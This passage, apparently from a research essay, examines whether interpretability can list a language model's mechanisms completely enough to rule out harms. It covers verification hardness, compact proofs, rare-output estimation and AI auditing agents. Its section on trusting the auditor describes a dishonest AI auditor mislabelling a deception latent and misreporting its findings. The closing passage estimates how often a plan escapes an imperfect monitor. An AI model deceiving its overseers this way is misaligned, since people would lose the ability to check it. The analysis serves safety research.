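For a dense model, a list of subcomponents could still be extremely long. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* notes that the largest models have more than a trillion parameters, while the human genome has 3.1 billion nucleotides. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports one live subcomponent for about every 2,800 weights. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights would have about 350 million subcomponents, and checking each for ten minutes would take one person nearly 30,000 working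 years. Nobody has decomposed a model that large, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

The entries may not be unique either. The layer that passes two dimensions through unchanged needs two subcomponents, but any two perpendicular directions would work equally well. The choice of directions doesn't matter there because both subcomponents always act together. It would matter if researchers judged a mechanism by the direction of one of its subcomponents.

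Even a complete and correct list wouldn't explain which subcomponents act on which inputs. There are about 10⁴³² ways to choose 205 of the 9,972 subcomponents, so listing activity patterns is as hopeless as it was for features. VPD predicts the right set for each prompt with a second transformer, which reads the original model's activations from every layer. That transformer is accurate enough to be useful, but nobody has explained it either.

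The original model doesn't need these predictions, because it always uses all its weights. Whether a subcomponent matters depends on the attention patterns and on the neurons, which apply a nonlinear function to the combined signals from several subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influences another but not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from a graph alone. Their preliminary analysis suggests that subcomponents may interact more simply at neurons than in the worst case. They suspect this is because few subcomponents could be removed if many of them interacted. To check whether the explanation holds throughout even this small model, researchers would have to describe how signals combine at 12,288 neurons.

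## From a complete list to a claim about all inputs

Even if researchers described how signals combine at every neuron, and so had a complete list of a model's parts, they might still be unable to say what the model will never do. Similarly, someone who has read every step of a hash function can't say which input gives a particular output.

### A network with nothing left to explain

A logical formula might have 300 variables, each true or false, and 1,200 clauses. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or", as in (x₁ or not x₂ or x₃). An assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula if it makes every clause true.

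A small ReLU network can test assignments. Its inputs are the variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and it has one neuron for each clause. The neuron for the clause above computes

ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃)

The clause is false only when x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, and the neuron then outputs 1. On every other assignment, at least one of the three subtracted terms is 1, so the neuron outputs 0. Each clause neuron therefore outputs 1 if its clause is false and 0 otherwise. The output neuron computes ReLU(1 − the sum of the clause neurons), which is 1 if every clause is true and 0 otherwise.

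The network has 1,201 neurons and about 6,000 nonzero parameters. It has no superposition and no reconstruction error, and at ten minutes a neuron, one person could check all of it in five weeks. But deciding whether the output can ever be positive means deciding whether any of the 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) assignments satisfies the formula, which is the satisfiability problem. Good solvers can settle many formulas of this size, because a few choices often rule out huge blocks of assignments. As the number of variables grows, though, every known method takes exponentially long on some formulas.

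The two possible answers also need different evidence. If someone finds an assignment that makes the output positive, anyone can confirm it by running the network once. If the output is never positive, nobody knows a kind of evidence for this that is always short. An enumeration claim is of this second kind, because it is a claim that something never happens.

Now suppose the output neuron switches on a harmful behaviour in a larger model. The list would show exactly what condition triggers the behaviour, so an inspector could reject the model even if the formula were too hard to solve. But rejecting models on this basis works only if acceptable models rarely contain such possible triggers. In a model with superposition, nearly every latent has some small virtual weight to a harmful one, so an inspector who rejected every model in which a harmful latent might conceivably become active would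 reject them all. To approve any model, the inspector has to know which combinations of latents prompts can actually produce.

### Verifying ReLU networks

The example assumes that every input is exactly 0 or 1. This assumption suits a language model, whose inputs are discrete tokens, but many networks accept any number in a range. If every input is ½, each clause neuron receives 1 − 1½ = −½ and stays off, so the output is 1 for any formula. Adding one neuron per variable fixes this. For x between 0 and 1, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. If the output neuron also subtracts this distance for every input, its output can be positive only if rounding the inputs gives an assignment that satisfies the formula.

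*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used a similar construction to show that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input within given limits leads to an output within given limits. Because it is NP-complete, a fast method for it would also give fast methods for satisfiability and thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. The proof needs to exclude inputs such as ½, but the printed version fails to do so. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem remains hard for networks with just one layer.

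Katz and colleagues also showed that hard problems can have manageable cases. They tested their verifier on 45 networks from a prototype system that gives aircraft turning advice to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons, so checking every pattern of active neurons could mean solving 2³⁰⁰ cases, as many as the formula has assignments. Their method treats the network as a set of equations and temporarily lets a neuron's input and output violate the ReLU rule. It fixes these violations one by one, and splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only for neurons that need repeated fixes. Often it had to split on only about 10% of the neurons.

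For 41 of the 45 networks, the verifier proved that a certain score stays below a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The proofs took about four and a half days of computing, and the verifier timed out on the other four networks. It also found an input on which one network gave inconsistent advice. It timed out while checking whether one of the networks ever advises a strong turn when the aircraft are far apart vertically.

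These are guarantees about every input in a range, and nobody had to understand the networks to obtain them. But the networks are tiny compared with language models. One feed-forward layer of a language model might have 16,384 neurons, more than fifty times as many as one of these entire networks, and the model applies that layer to every token.

### Which questions about circuits are hard

Producing a complete list is a separate problem from using it. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how quickly any method could answer various questions about circuits. They defined a circuit as a subset of the neurons in a feed-forward network. In the table, "hard" means at least as hard as satisfiability, and "fast" means the time needed grows only as a power of the network's size.

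| What to find or check | For given inputs | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit of limited size that gives the same output by itself | Hard | Harder still |
| A limited number of neurons whose removal changes the output | Hard | Hard |
| A limited set of neurons that overlaps every circuit sufficient for the output | Hard | Hard |
| Whether removing up to k neurons from a named set leaves the output unchanged | Hard, but fast if the set is small | Hard, but fast if the set and the number of input neurons are small |
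| A sufficient circuit, of any size, with at least one neuron it can't do without | Fast | Unknown |
| Neurons that are active on one set of examples and not on another | Fast | Unknown |

The first question becomes harder when the circuit must agree with the network on all inputs, because it then requires a search for a circuit and, for each candidate, a search for an input on which it disagrees with the network. Even a machine that solved satisfiability instantly could check only one proposed circuit at a time.

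Considering only shallow networks or small circuits doesn't generally remove the difficulty, and neither does accepting an approximate answer, such as a circuit with only a fixed number of neurons more than the smallest. Counting the sufficient circuits is at least as hard as counting the assignments that satisfy a formula.

A simple way to answer the fifth question for one input is to remove the neurons one at a time, in any order. The output is right at the start and, except in trivial cases, wrong once every neuron is gone, so some removal must change it from right to wrong. The neurons left just before that removal are a sufficient circuit, and that circuit needs the neuron removed next. A computer can find such a removal among a million neurons in about twenty runs by repeatedly halving the search range.

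The resulting circuit may contain any number of neurons it doesn't need. Adolfi and colleagues think popular search methods, which remove one component at a time, tend to find such circuits. This would help explain why researchers often find that a circuit has unnecessary parts, or matches the model on the test examples but fails on others.

Worst-case hardness shows that no fast method works for every network, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that satisfiability has no fast method. A particular trained network could still be easy to analyse. Training might tend to produce networks with regular structure that makes these questions easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but say that the experimental evidence so far points against it. That evidence is mostly the mixed results of existing search methods, which could be due to weak methods as much as to difficult networks.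 The proofs also treat individual neurons as the units, and some questions might be easier with other units.

However, safety claims can't always assume that a network is typical, because someone with access to the model's weights could deliberately add the 1,201 neurons for a hard formula.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a trained network makes it easier to prove something about its behavior on all inputs. They trained 151 small transformers, from different random starts, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had one attention head, no feed-forward layer and about 8,300 parameters. There are only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so a computer could test them all. On average, the models were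 right on 99.92% of them.

The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so if the two largest numbers are 30 and 31, the 31 gets about 77% of the attention and the 30 gets most of the rest. It copies reliably except for numbers below about 7, and only one input in 7,000 consists entirely of numbers that small.

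Each proof has two parts. A program calculates a number from the model's weights, and a mathematical argument shows that this number can't be higher than the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the arithmetic operations the program needs. They wrote 102 such programs, including these:

| Method of proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed | Inputs not covered |
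|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% | 13,000 |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 790,000 |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | 5 million |
| The same, without tracking shared variables | 2 million | 34.9% | 11 million |

The first row leaves out only the inputs that the average model gets wrong. In the other rows, the model gets most of the uncovered inputs right, but the proof can't account for them.

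The second method is four million times shorter than the first. It relies only on the fact that, ignoring position, each number in the input adds its own term to the head's total before the softmax divides by the sum. The total for the input 5, 9, 40, 12 is therefore the average of the totals for 5, 5, 40, 12 and 9, 9, 40, 12. If the model gets both of those right, it must also get the original right, so the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power.

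The shortest proofs need fewer operations than there are inputs, so they can't check even these simpler cases one at a time. They replace parts of the model with simplified versions taken from the explanation, for example by treating attention as if it depended only on a number's size. They then assume the worst case for whatever the simplification leaves out.

How much this weakens the guarantee depends on how well the proof tracks the variables that the parts share. Suppose one part contributes y and another contributes −y, where y is between 0 and 10. Their sum is always 0, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gets 0 − 10 = −10, because it lets y be 0 in the first part and 10 in the second. In the shortest proofs, accounting for shared variables doubled the guaranteed accuracy from 35% to 70% with little change in length. Some short proofs without such refinements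 guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%.

Gross and colleagues also counted how many free numbers each proof leaves unexplained. A proof that runs the model on every input leaves about a billion, because the model has 64 outputs for each of 16.8 million inputs. The shortest proofs leave only about 8,000, which supports the idea that shorter proofs need more understanding. Proofs of the same length gave better guarantees for models that fitted the explanation more closely. The method did not work well on the part of the model that does the copying, because the researchers could not describe that part more briefly than by multiplying out its matrices.

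The experiment therefore partly supports the hope behind enumeration. Understanding the model made it possible to replace an exhaustive test with a much shorter calculation that still covered every input. But shorter calculations gave weaker guarantees, and no proof that relied on the whole explanation guaranteed an accuracy close to the model's true accuracy.

### Why small errors spoil the proofs

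Gross and colleagues identified what they call compounding structureless errors as the main obstacle. The table that sets the head's attention is a product of several matrices. A simple approximation of the finished table has a small error. When they approximated each matrix separately, the errors were also small, but the proof had to allow for the worst way those errors could combine. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee worthless.

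Random matrices show how quickly this can happen. Suppose a large square matrix of random weights leaves the length of a typical vector unchanged. It will still stretch some vectors by a factor of almost 2. After 40 such matrices, a typical error is about as large as it was at the start, but a proof that uses only the maximum stretch of each matrix must allow for the error to grow by a factor of up to 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. The true maximum is much lower, because a vector that one matrix stretches the most rarely comes out in the direction that the next matrix stretches the most. Proving this would require multiplying the matrices together, which the nonlinear steps in a real network make impossible.

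Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why small errors stay small. They cite Hänni and colleagues' result that even untrained networks can correct errors. If Gross and colleagues are right, a complete and accurate account of every mechanism might still not give a short proof, because the proof would also have to deal with everything outside those mechanisms. In a language model, interference weights seem a likely example, since they are numerous and individually tiny, and they mostly cancel out.

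Later work has treated compact proofs partly as a way to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a test of how accurate and simple any mechanistic explanation is, and lists Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) as further studies that use it. Such a test is useful even if the guarantees stay weak, because an explanation that leaves out something important should give a worse guarantee, but might still pass tests on a sample of inputs.

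### Settling for an average

The compact proofs bound a model's average accuracy, which is a weaker claim than one about every input. Such a bound can rule out all failures only if it is extremely close to perfect accuracy. With 16.8 million equally likely inputs, a proof would have to guarantee an accuracy above 1 − 1/16,800,000 to show that the model never fails. For prompts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the guaranteed accuracy would have to be within 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ of 1.

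A looser bound could still be useful, such as a guarantee that a model gives dangerous advice on at most one prompt in a million. To support it, an enumeration would need to include a limit on how much each entry's description can differ from what the network does, and an account of how these errors combine. Researchers can't yet provide such limits for dictionaries of latents, because they measure reconstruction error only on a sample of text.

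The bound would also need a formal definition of the prompts it averages over. Gross and colleagues could treat every input as equally likely, but nobody has an exact description of the prompts a deployed model will receive. If attackers choose some of those prompts, the average over ordinary ones may not matter much.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Another option is to give up proof and estimate how likely the bad output is. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a particular token would be a model's top prediction when this happens too rarely to show up in an ordinary sample. They tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight artificial kinds of prompt, such as strings of random hexadecimal characters. Each token in a prompt was independent of the others.

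Wu and Hilton chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true values by running the model on 4.3 billion prompts, but allowed each method only about 65,000 runs. Even in 4.3 billion runs, the rarest tokens would appear only about four times each, so estimates for much rarer outputs would be very hard to check.

Their first approach, importance sampling, samples prompts that are more likely to produce the token, then weights the results to correct for that choice. Suppose the output requires two particular tokens in the prompt, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so it occurs once in 100 million prompts. If a researcher raises the probability of each token to ½, the output occurs a quarter of the time. Each occurrence is weighted by (0.0001/0.5)², or 4 × 10⁻⁸, so the estimate is a quarter of that, 10⁻⁸, which matches the true probability.

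Their second approach, activation extrapolation, can make an estimate without finding a prompt that produces the target token. The best version records the model's activations just before the output on n prompts, splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 samples into about 4 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token.

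Importance sampling was generally more accurate than extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. But Wu and Hilton saw more long-term promise in extrapolation. Importance sampling fails when nobody can find a prompt that produces a bad output, and so does adversarial training. A good estimate that needed no such prompt would let developers train a model to make the output less likely without having seen it.

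In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found problems with both approaches. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable prompt and gave an estimate of exactly zero. Extrapolation's estimates tended to be too high, because the two parts of the activations are uncorrelated but not independent. Wu and Hilton had dealt with zeros by adjusting the estimates to fit the known answers, which nobody could do for a deployed model.

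Parulekar and Liu's alternative reaches the rare output in stages. Nine stages with a probability of 1/10 each give a combined probability of one in a billion. Starting from a collection of activations, the method might keep the tenth that come closest to producing the target token, make slightly altered copies of them, and repeat. The copies must stay similar to activations that real prompts produce, so the method fits a distribution to a sample. The accuracy of its estimates depends on how good that fit is.

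Whether the new method was better depended on how Parulekar and Liu scored mistakes. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat extrapolation on the models with one and four layers and nearly tied on the other. When underestimates counted much more heavily, extrapolation could do better because it tended to overestimate. Wu and Hilton used a score of this second kind, which gives a penalty of 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate, 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate, and infinity for an estimate of zero. For a safety check, a method that errs towards false alarms may be the better choice, provided people have the resources to investigate them.

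Even a good estimate can't establish that something never happens. In the formula with 1,200 clauses, a random assignment has a ⅛ chance of making any given clause false. If the clauses were independent, the chance that all of them are true would be (⅞)¹²⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷⁰, so we would estimate that about 5 × 10²⁰ of the 2³⁰⁰ assignments satisfy the formula. But if eight of the clauses use the same three variables and cover all eight combinations of negations, every assignment makes one of those eight false. The estimate would then still be 5 × 10²⁰, even though no assignment satisfies the formula.

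A list of mechanisms could correct this mistake by showing that the eight clauses share variables. For a language model, the list would need to include how often each latent is active on the chosen prompts, which latents depend on one another, and how those dependencies change from layer to layer. The extrapolation methods these researchers tested don't use this information. They treat everything before the final activations as a source of samples.

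### Claims about named circuits

Researchers could also make a claim about one part of a model at a time. Elhage and colleagues suggested something similar, checking that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes up a related goal, automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

Some claims about a single connection are easy to prove for every prompt. Suppose a model of width 4,096 rescales its residual stream to a length of 64 before each layer reads it, and a deception latent reads along a direction of length 1. The latent's strength cannot exceed 64. An attention head also cannot give a token more than 100% of its attention. If the virtual weight through that head to a second latent, which determines the answer, is 0.001, the deception latent can contribute at most 0.064 by this route on any prompt. Any rescaling before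 the second latent reads the signal would need its own limit.

Unlike an attribution graph, this limit doesn't depend on the attention pattern of one prompt. But it covers only one route, and a thousand similar routes could together contribute 64. Ten layers of 32 heads create about 10¹⁵ routes between two latents, so adding up their worst cases would probably give a limit too large to be useful. Gross and colleagues encountered the same compounding problem in a model with a single head.

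Proving the claim from an enumeration would therefore require listing every route into the named circuit, including those through reconstruction error, and showing that their contributions can't all add together. It would also require showing that the latent called "deception" covers everything the claim is about, which absorption makes doubtful.

Backups for the named circuit need a separate check, and Adolfi and colleagues' results offer some help. If researchers suspect that 20 neurons back each other up, they can remove every combination of them on a given prompt, which takes about a million runs. The test would find any backup among those 20 for that prompt, but it would miss backups that involve neurons outside the 20.

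## Ways to avoid checking every item

Testing every combination of 20 suspected backups is feasible, but a full audit would have to cover millions of latents and far more connections. Researchers could reduce the work by grouping similar items, having AI systems do the checking, or checking only part of the list. These shortcuts work well for learning what a model usually does, but they provide much weaker evidence that it never does something.

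### Families of features

Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, asked what would happen if features let researchers avoid the exponentially large activation space, but there were too many features to understand. He hoped that features would be organised in some way, so that researchers could simplify again by replacing a long list of features with a shorter list of groups. A large database can be easy to understand despite its many entries, because the entries share a structure.

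The simplest kind of group is a feature family, whose members do the same thing for different values of some variable. Vision models have families of features that respond to one pattern at different orientations, sizes or hues, and the circuits that connect them vary in the same way. For example, two layers might each have one detector for each of 12 evenly spaced orientations. There are 144 weights between them, but if each weight depends only on the difference between the two orientations, 12 numbers determine all 144. Anyone who understands the connections to one detector then understands the connections to the other 11.

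Families with more variables save more work. Olah cites neurons in language models that respond to a particular token in a particular language. A family covering 10,000 tokens in 50 languages would have 500,000 members, but a list of the tokens and a list of the languages, with 10,050 entries in total, could describe it.

A family shortens a safety check only if its members follow the rule. A computer can compare each weight with the value the rule predicts, so people need to examine only the exceptions. In a language model, however, interference might make the list of exceptions almost as long as the original table.

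Researchers can also group features by how strongly they connect to each other. Olah describes vision networks built with separate branches, where similar neurons gathered in the same branch, at least in the earlier layers. A small experiment on a network without branches found signs of the same organisation in its weights. Olah expected language models to have such structure too, but thought superposition was hiding it.

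Later work has found some of this structure in language models. Ameisen and colleagues found latents for addition that form a family, varying with the final digits. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) found that prompts in the same language activate similar sets of latents in Google's Gemma 2 models. But addition is a small, regular task, and the second study grouped prompts rather than the connections between latents.

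Groups are most useful to an inspector when their members are interchangeable. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested whether attention heads are interchangeable by swapping the weights of two heads, which should barely change the model's output if both do the same job. They used the size of the change to score groupings from −1 to 1, where a high score means that heads resemble others in their own group more than heads in other groups. On five tasks, groups that human experts had published scored between 0.02 and 0.21, while random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The experts' groups therefore reflect some real similarity between heads, but an inspector couldn't safely check one head and assume that the rest of its group was the same.

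Olah also hoped that many features would recur in different models, so that researchers could reuse explanations from one model in another. They would still have to check that a recurring feature had the same connections in each new model.

### Having AI systems do the checking

One copy of a language model can describe a latent and another can test the description, as in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments. Newer systems, called interpretability agents, also design their own experiments. In Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system, a language model reads the passages that activate a latent most strongly and proposes an explanation. It then writes 12 prompts that should activate the latent and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, runs them through the network and scores the explanation. It revises the explanation based on the failures and repeats the process for a few rounds. The first explanation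 of one latent was about expressions of technical knowledge, and the revised versions correctly added that the text was informal French.

A revised explanation scored best for 64% to 83% of latents, depending on which language model wrote the explanations. But each original explanation had up to four revisions, and if four revisions and the original were all equally good, a revision would score best 80% of the time by chance. These figures are therefore weak evidence that revision helps, and they don't measure how often the final explanation is right.

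The cost depends on the language model and the number of experiments. The table assumes one cent for a short explanation with a quick test, and one dollar for a longer investigation:

| | 12 million latents | 7 × 10¹³ pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One cent each | $120,000 | $700 billion |
| One dollar each | $12 million | $70 trillion |

A large company could afford to check all the latents found in one layer at either price. Checking pairs would cost far more, even if the company checked only those that are active together on ordinary text. Ten million tokens could activate up to 4.5 × 10¹¹ pairs, which would cost $4.5 billion to check at one cent each. If prices fell a thousandfold, checking all the pairs would cost $700 million at the lower price, but checking the 3 × 10²⁰ triples would still cost about $3 quadrillion. Automation therefore makes it possible to describe a long list of features,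 but it doesn't prevent the explosion in the number of groups.

### How often the agents are wrong

To measure error rates, researchers need networks whose mechanisms they already know. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs. The programs did things like counting or sorting, and the circuits contained 163 components, each an attention head or a feed-forward layer. An agent received each circuit and a few examples of its inputs and outputs. It had to give each component one of five role labels, describe what it did, and work out the task. Khan and colleagues also tried the agent on a circuit of ten components that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model:

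| Language model running the agent | Labels right | Tasks right | Llama components right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 6 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | Not tested |

Always choosing the most common label would have been right 44% of the time. Gemini identified the most tasks in the small transformers but did worst on Llama, where it often mistook signals correlated with the answer for its causes. An agent's error rate on small test networks may therefore be a poor predictor of its error rate on a real model.

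The agents usually proposed reasonable explanations, at least with the stronger language models, but went wrong when testing them. Between 7% and 48% of their attempts to run code failed, and some experiments tested only part of the explanation. Khan and colleagues also tried Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the tasks. It identified the tasks as accurately as the specialised agent. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases and never loaded it in four others, so a correct answer doesn't show that the agent examined the mechanism.

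If an agent mislabelled latents as often as the best one mislabelled components, a list of 12 million latents would contain about 2.5 million mistakes. Having five agents label each latent and using the majority's label would reduce this to about 790,000 if their mistakes were independent. The number would probably be higher in practice, because agents that use similar language models tend to make similar mistakes. Newer language models may make fewer mistakes.

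Comparing agents with human experts also has problems. Haklay and colleagues built an agent that ran an average of 14 experiments and other tool calls per component, and compared its explanations with those in six published studies. The agent did no better than the same language model, Claude Opus 4.1, given a fixed set of results in a single request. The model had also memorised at least one of the published circuits. The human explanations were not always reliable either. One study had labelled a head as attending to the previous token, but on 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to that token only 42% of the time.

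### Whether to trust the auditor

Olah accepted that researchers might eventually need automation, but he wanted to avoid it if possible. If developers rely on one AI system to decide whether another is safe, they need a reason to trust the first. A dishonest auditor could label a latent for misleading people as "politeness" and choose a description that correctly predicted the latent's activity on the usual test prompts. Olah thought people could probably find ways around this problem, but many of these workarounds would make interpretability more likely to fail at the same time as other safety methods.

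One partial remedy is to tamper with the auditor's evidence. Haklay and colleagues mixed real experimental results with scrambled ones to see whether their agent was relying on its memory of a published circuit. Its accuracy fell sharply only when more than 70% of each result was scrambled, so the agent used the evidence but could reach much the same answers with a lot of it scrambled. Such a test can catch an auditor that ignores its experiments, but not one that interprets them correctly and misreports what it found.

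If an auditor supplied a proof, developers wouldn't have to trust the auditor. Olah compares automated interpretability to the four colour theorem, which computers proved in a way that people can't follow. A simple program can check every step of a formal proof, whoever wrote it. Gross and colleagues' accuracy bounds have a similar advantage, because they hold even if the explanation behind them is wrong. But those bounds were weak even for tiny transformers.

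People could also check a random sample of the auditor's labels. A sample of 400 would measure an error rate of about 20% to within four percentage points. Sampling is a good way to test an auditor's general competence, but it would probably miss a handful of deliberate lies among 12 million labels.

### Searching for a named harm

Inspectors concerned about a particular harm can search only for the latents connected with it. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system searched for latents related to explosives by comparing prompts about dangerous subjects with similar harmless ones and picking out the latents whose activity differed most. In a similar search for latents tied to particular languages, automatic screening kept only 0.2% to 4% of the initial candidates.

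Such a search finds latents that are active on text about explosives, which are not necessarily the ones that make a model help someone build a bomb. To find those, an inspector could start from a latent that directly produces harmful answers and work backwards. That latent might have 12 million connections from an earlier layer, which would cost $120,000 to check at one cent each. If 100 of them mattered, checking the connections into those 100 earlier latents would cost another $12 million. One layer further back, the cost could reach $1.2 billion. Working backwards is still much cheaper than checking every pair, but an inspector who considers only the strongest connections at each step could miss many weak ones that add up.

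In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah suggested understanding small portions of a network rigorously and gradually extending them. The results for each portion could be useful long before the whole network was understood. Until then, however, signals from the unexplained part of the network could make a well-understood portion behave unexpectedly.

Targeted searches also can't be relied on to find dangers nobody had thought of. They depend on prompts that activate the right latents, so a mechanism with an unknown trigger would be hard to find.

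### Sampling the list

An inspector with no particular harm in mind could check latents at random. If 0.1% of a long list were bad, the chance of finding none among 3,000 randomly chosen items would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean sample of 3,000 therefore gives roughly 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of the items are bad. In a list of 12 million, that still allows for about 12,000 bad ones. Larger samples help, but slowly:

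| Latents checked, none of them bad | Bad latents that could remain, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | About 12,000 |
| 30,000 | About 1,200 |
| 300,000 | About 120 |
| 3 million | 10 |
| 11.4 million | 0 |

If the list contains only one bad latent, the inspector has to check 95% of the list to have a 95% chance of finding it. The table also assumes that the inspector recognises every bad latent in the sample. If they recognised only half of them, a clean sample of 3,000 would allow for about 24,000 bad latents.

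Factories accept this kind of uncertainty because a few faulty light bulbs in a large batch do little harm, but a single harmful mechanism in a language model can do serious damage. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, a debate between two researchers, Charbel-Raphaël argues that looking at random parts of a model won't be enough to rule out deception. He considers listing each type of feature instead, but thinks nobody has specified that procedure well.

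### Is full understanding feasible?

Researchers disagree about whether a complete account of a model is a sensible goal. Anthropic has been the most ambitious of the large AI companies. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a number close to the size of the largest dictionary, including its dead latents. He thought even a small model might have a billion or more concepts, and expected a model to contain millions of circuits. At one cent per description, describing a billion latents would cost $10 million, and describing all their pairs would cost $5 quadrillion.

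Anthropic's stated goal for 2027 was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems". That is a weaker aim than proving that a particular problem is absent, and it doesn't require a complete list of features and circuits. Anthropic's researchers still worked on complete accounts in 2026, for example by studying a tiny transformer's virtual weights.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that a huge model may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, to a paragraph. If that were possible, developers could probably have built a much smaller model. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They cite DeepMind's study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter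 model. Researchers spent months finding the components involved in one task, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 decomposition gives this argument some support, since their model performed much worse when it used only the parts it was supposed to need. But the argument mainly counts against a short summary of everything a model does. A short claim can have a very long justification. For example, "this program never deletes a file" is easy to understand, even if checking it means reading a million lines of code, and no single reader has to remember all of that code.

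Leo Gao, who led the work on transformers with sparse weights, defended full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compared it to using a debugger instead of guessing at a fault from a program's output. He also argued that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a new kind of model. He admitted full understanding might be impossible, but thought researchers were making measurable progress. The circuit found in 2022 for completing a sentence with the right name contained more than two dozen attention heads. In sparse models, his team could explain tasks of similar difficulty with about six neurons and attention channels, and a person could often understand such a circuit in a day.

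If each circuit took a day, a million would still take one person more than 4,000 working years. Gao also acknowledged that neurons and connections chosen at random were much harder to understand than those in the selected circuits, and that every existing method scored zero on the strictest tests. His next target was a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a 2018 language model with about 117 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model with 67 million parameters in 2026, and they haven't fully explained it.

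A commenter on Gao's post objected that people can't safely ignore the rest of a model when they answer a question about one part, because hidden structure elsewhere, such as backups, could make the answer wrong. The commenter had hoped for fairly robust arguments short of proof, but had become less optimistic because backups made even these difficult in practice.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, identify an assumption behind the whole debate, which is that people can understand everything important to a model's behaviour (the strong form) or most of it (the weak form). A model might instead use what they call alien concepts, which matter to its behaviour but which no person could understand, however good the explanation. Interpretability can succeed only if such concepts are rare or unimportant. They don't claim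 to show that either form of the assumption is true. Even if the weak form is true, a harmful mechanism could belong to the part that nobody can understand.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from trying to reverse engineer whole models to working on problems where it can measure progress, starting with the simplest methods that might work. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who heads the team, gave the example of Anthropic's study of whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested. Adding a direction to the model's activations worked better there than more complex methods. In 2026, Barez and colleagues listed this pragmatic approach as a research orientation separate from ambitious and automated interpretability.

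Enumeration is meant to support robust guarantees, but Nanda had already given up on those. *interview neel nanda on the race to read ai minds* quotes a 2025 interview in which he said he saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give them. The podcaster Robert Wiblin summarised Nanda's alternative as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, and combining this with other safety methods. If a monitor missed a concept 10% of the time, and the misses were independent, a plan that used the concept three times would escape notice once in a thousand attempts. But the plan would escape notice every time if the concept were among the 10% that the monitor never picks up.
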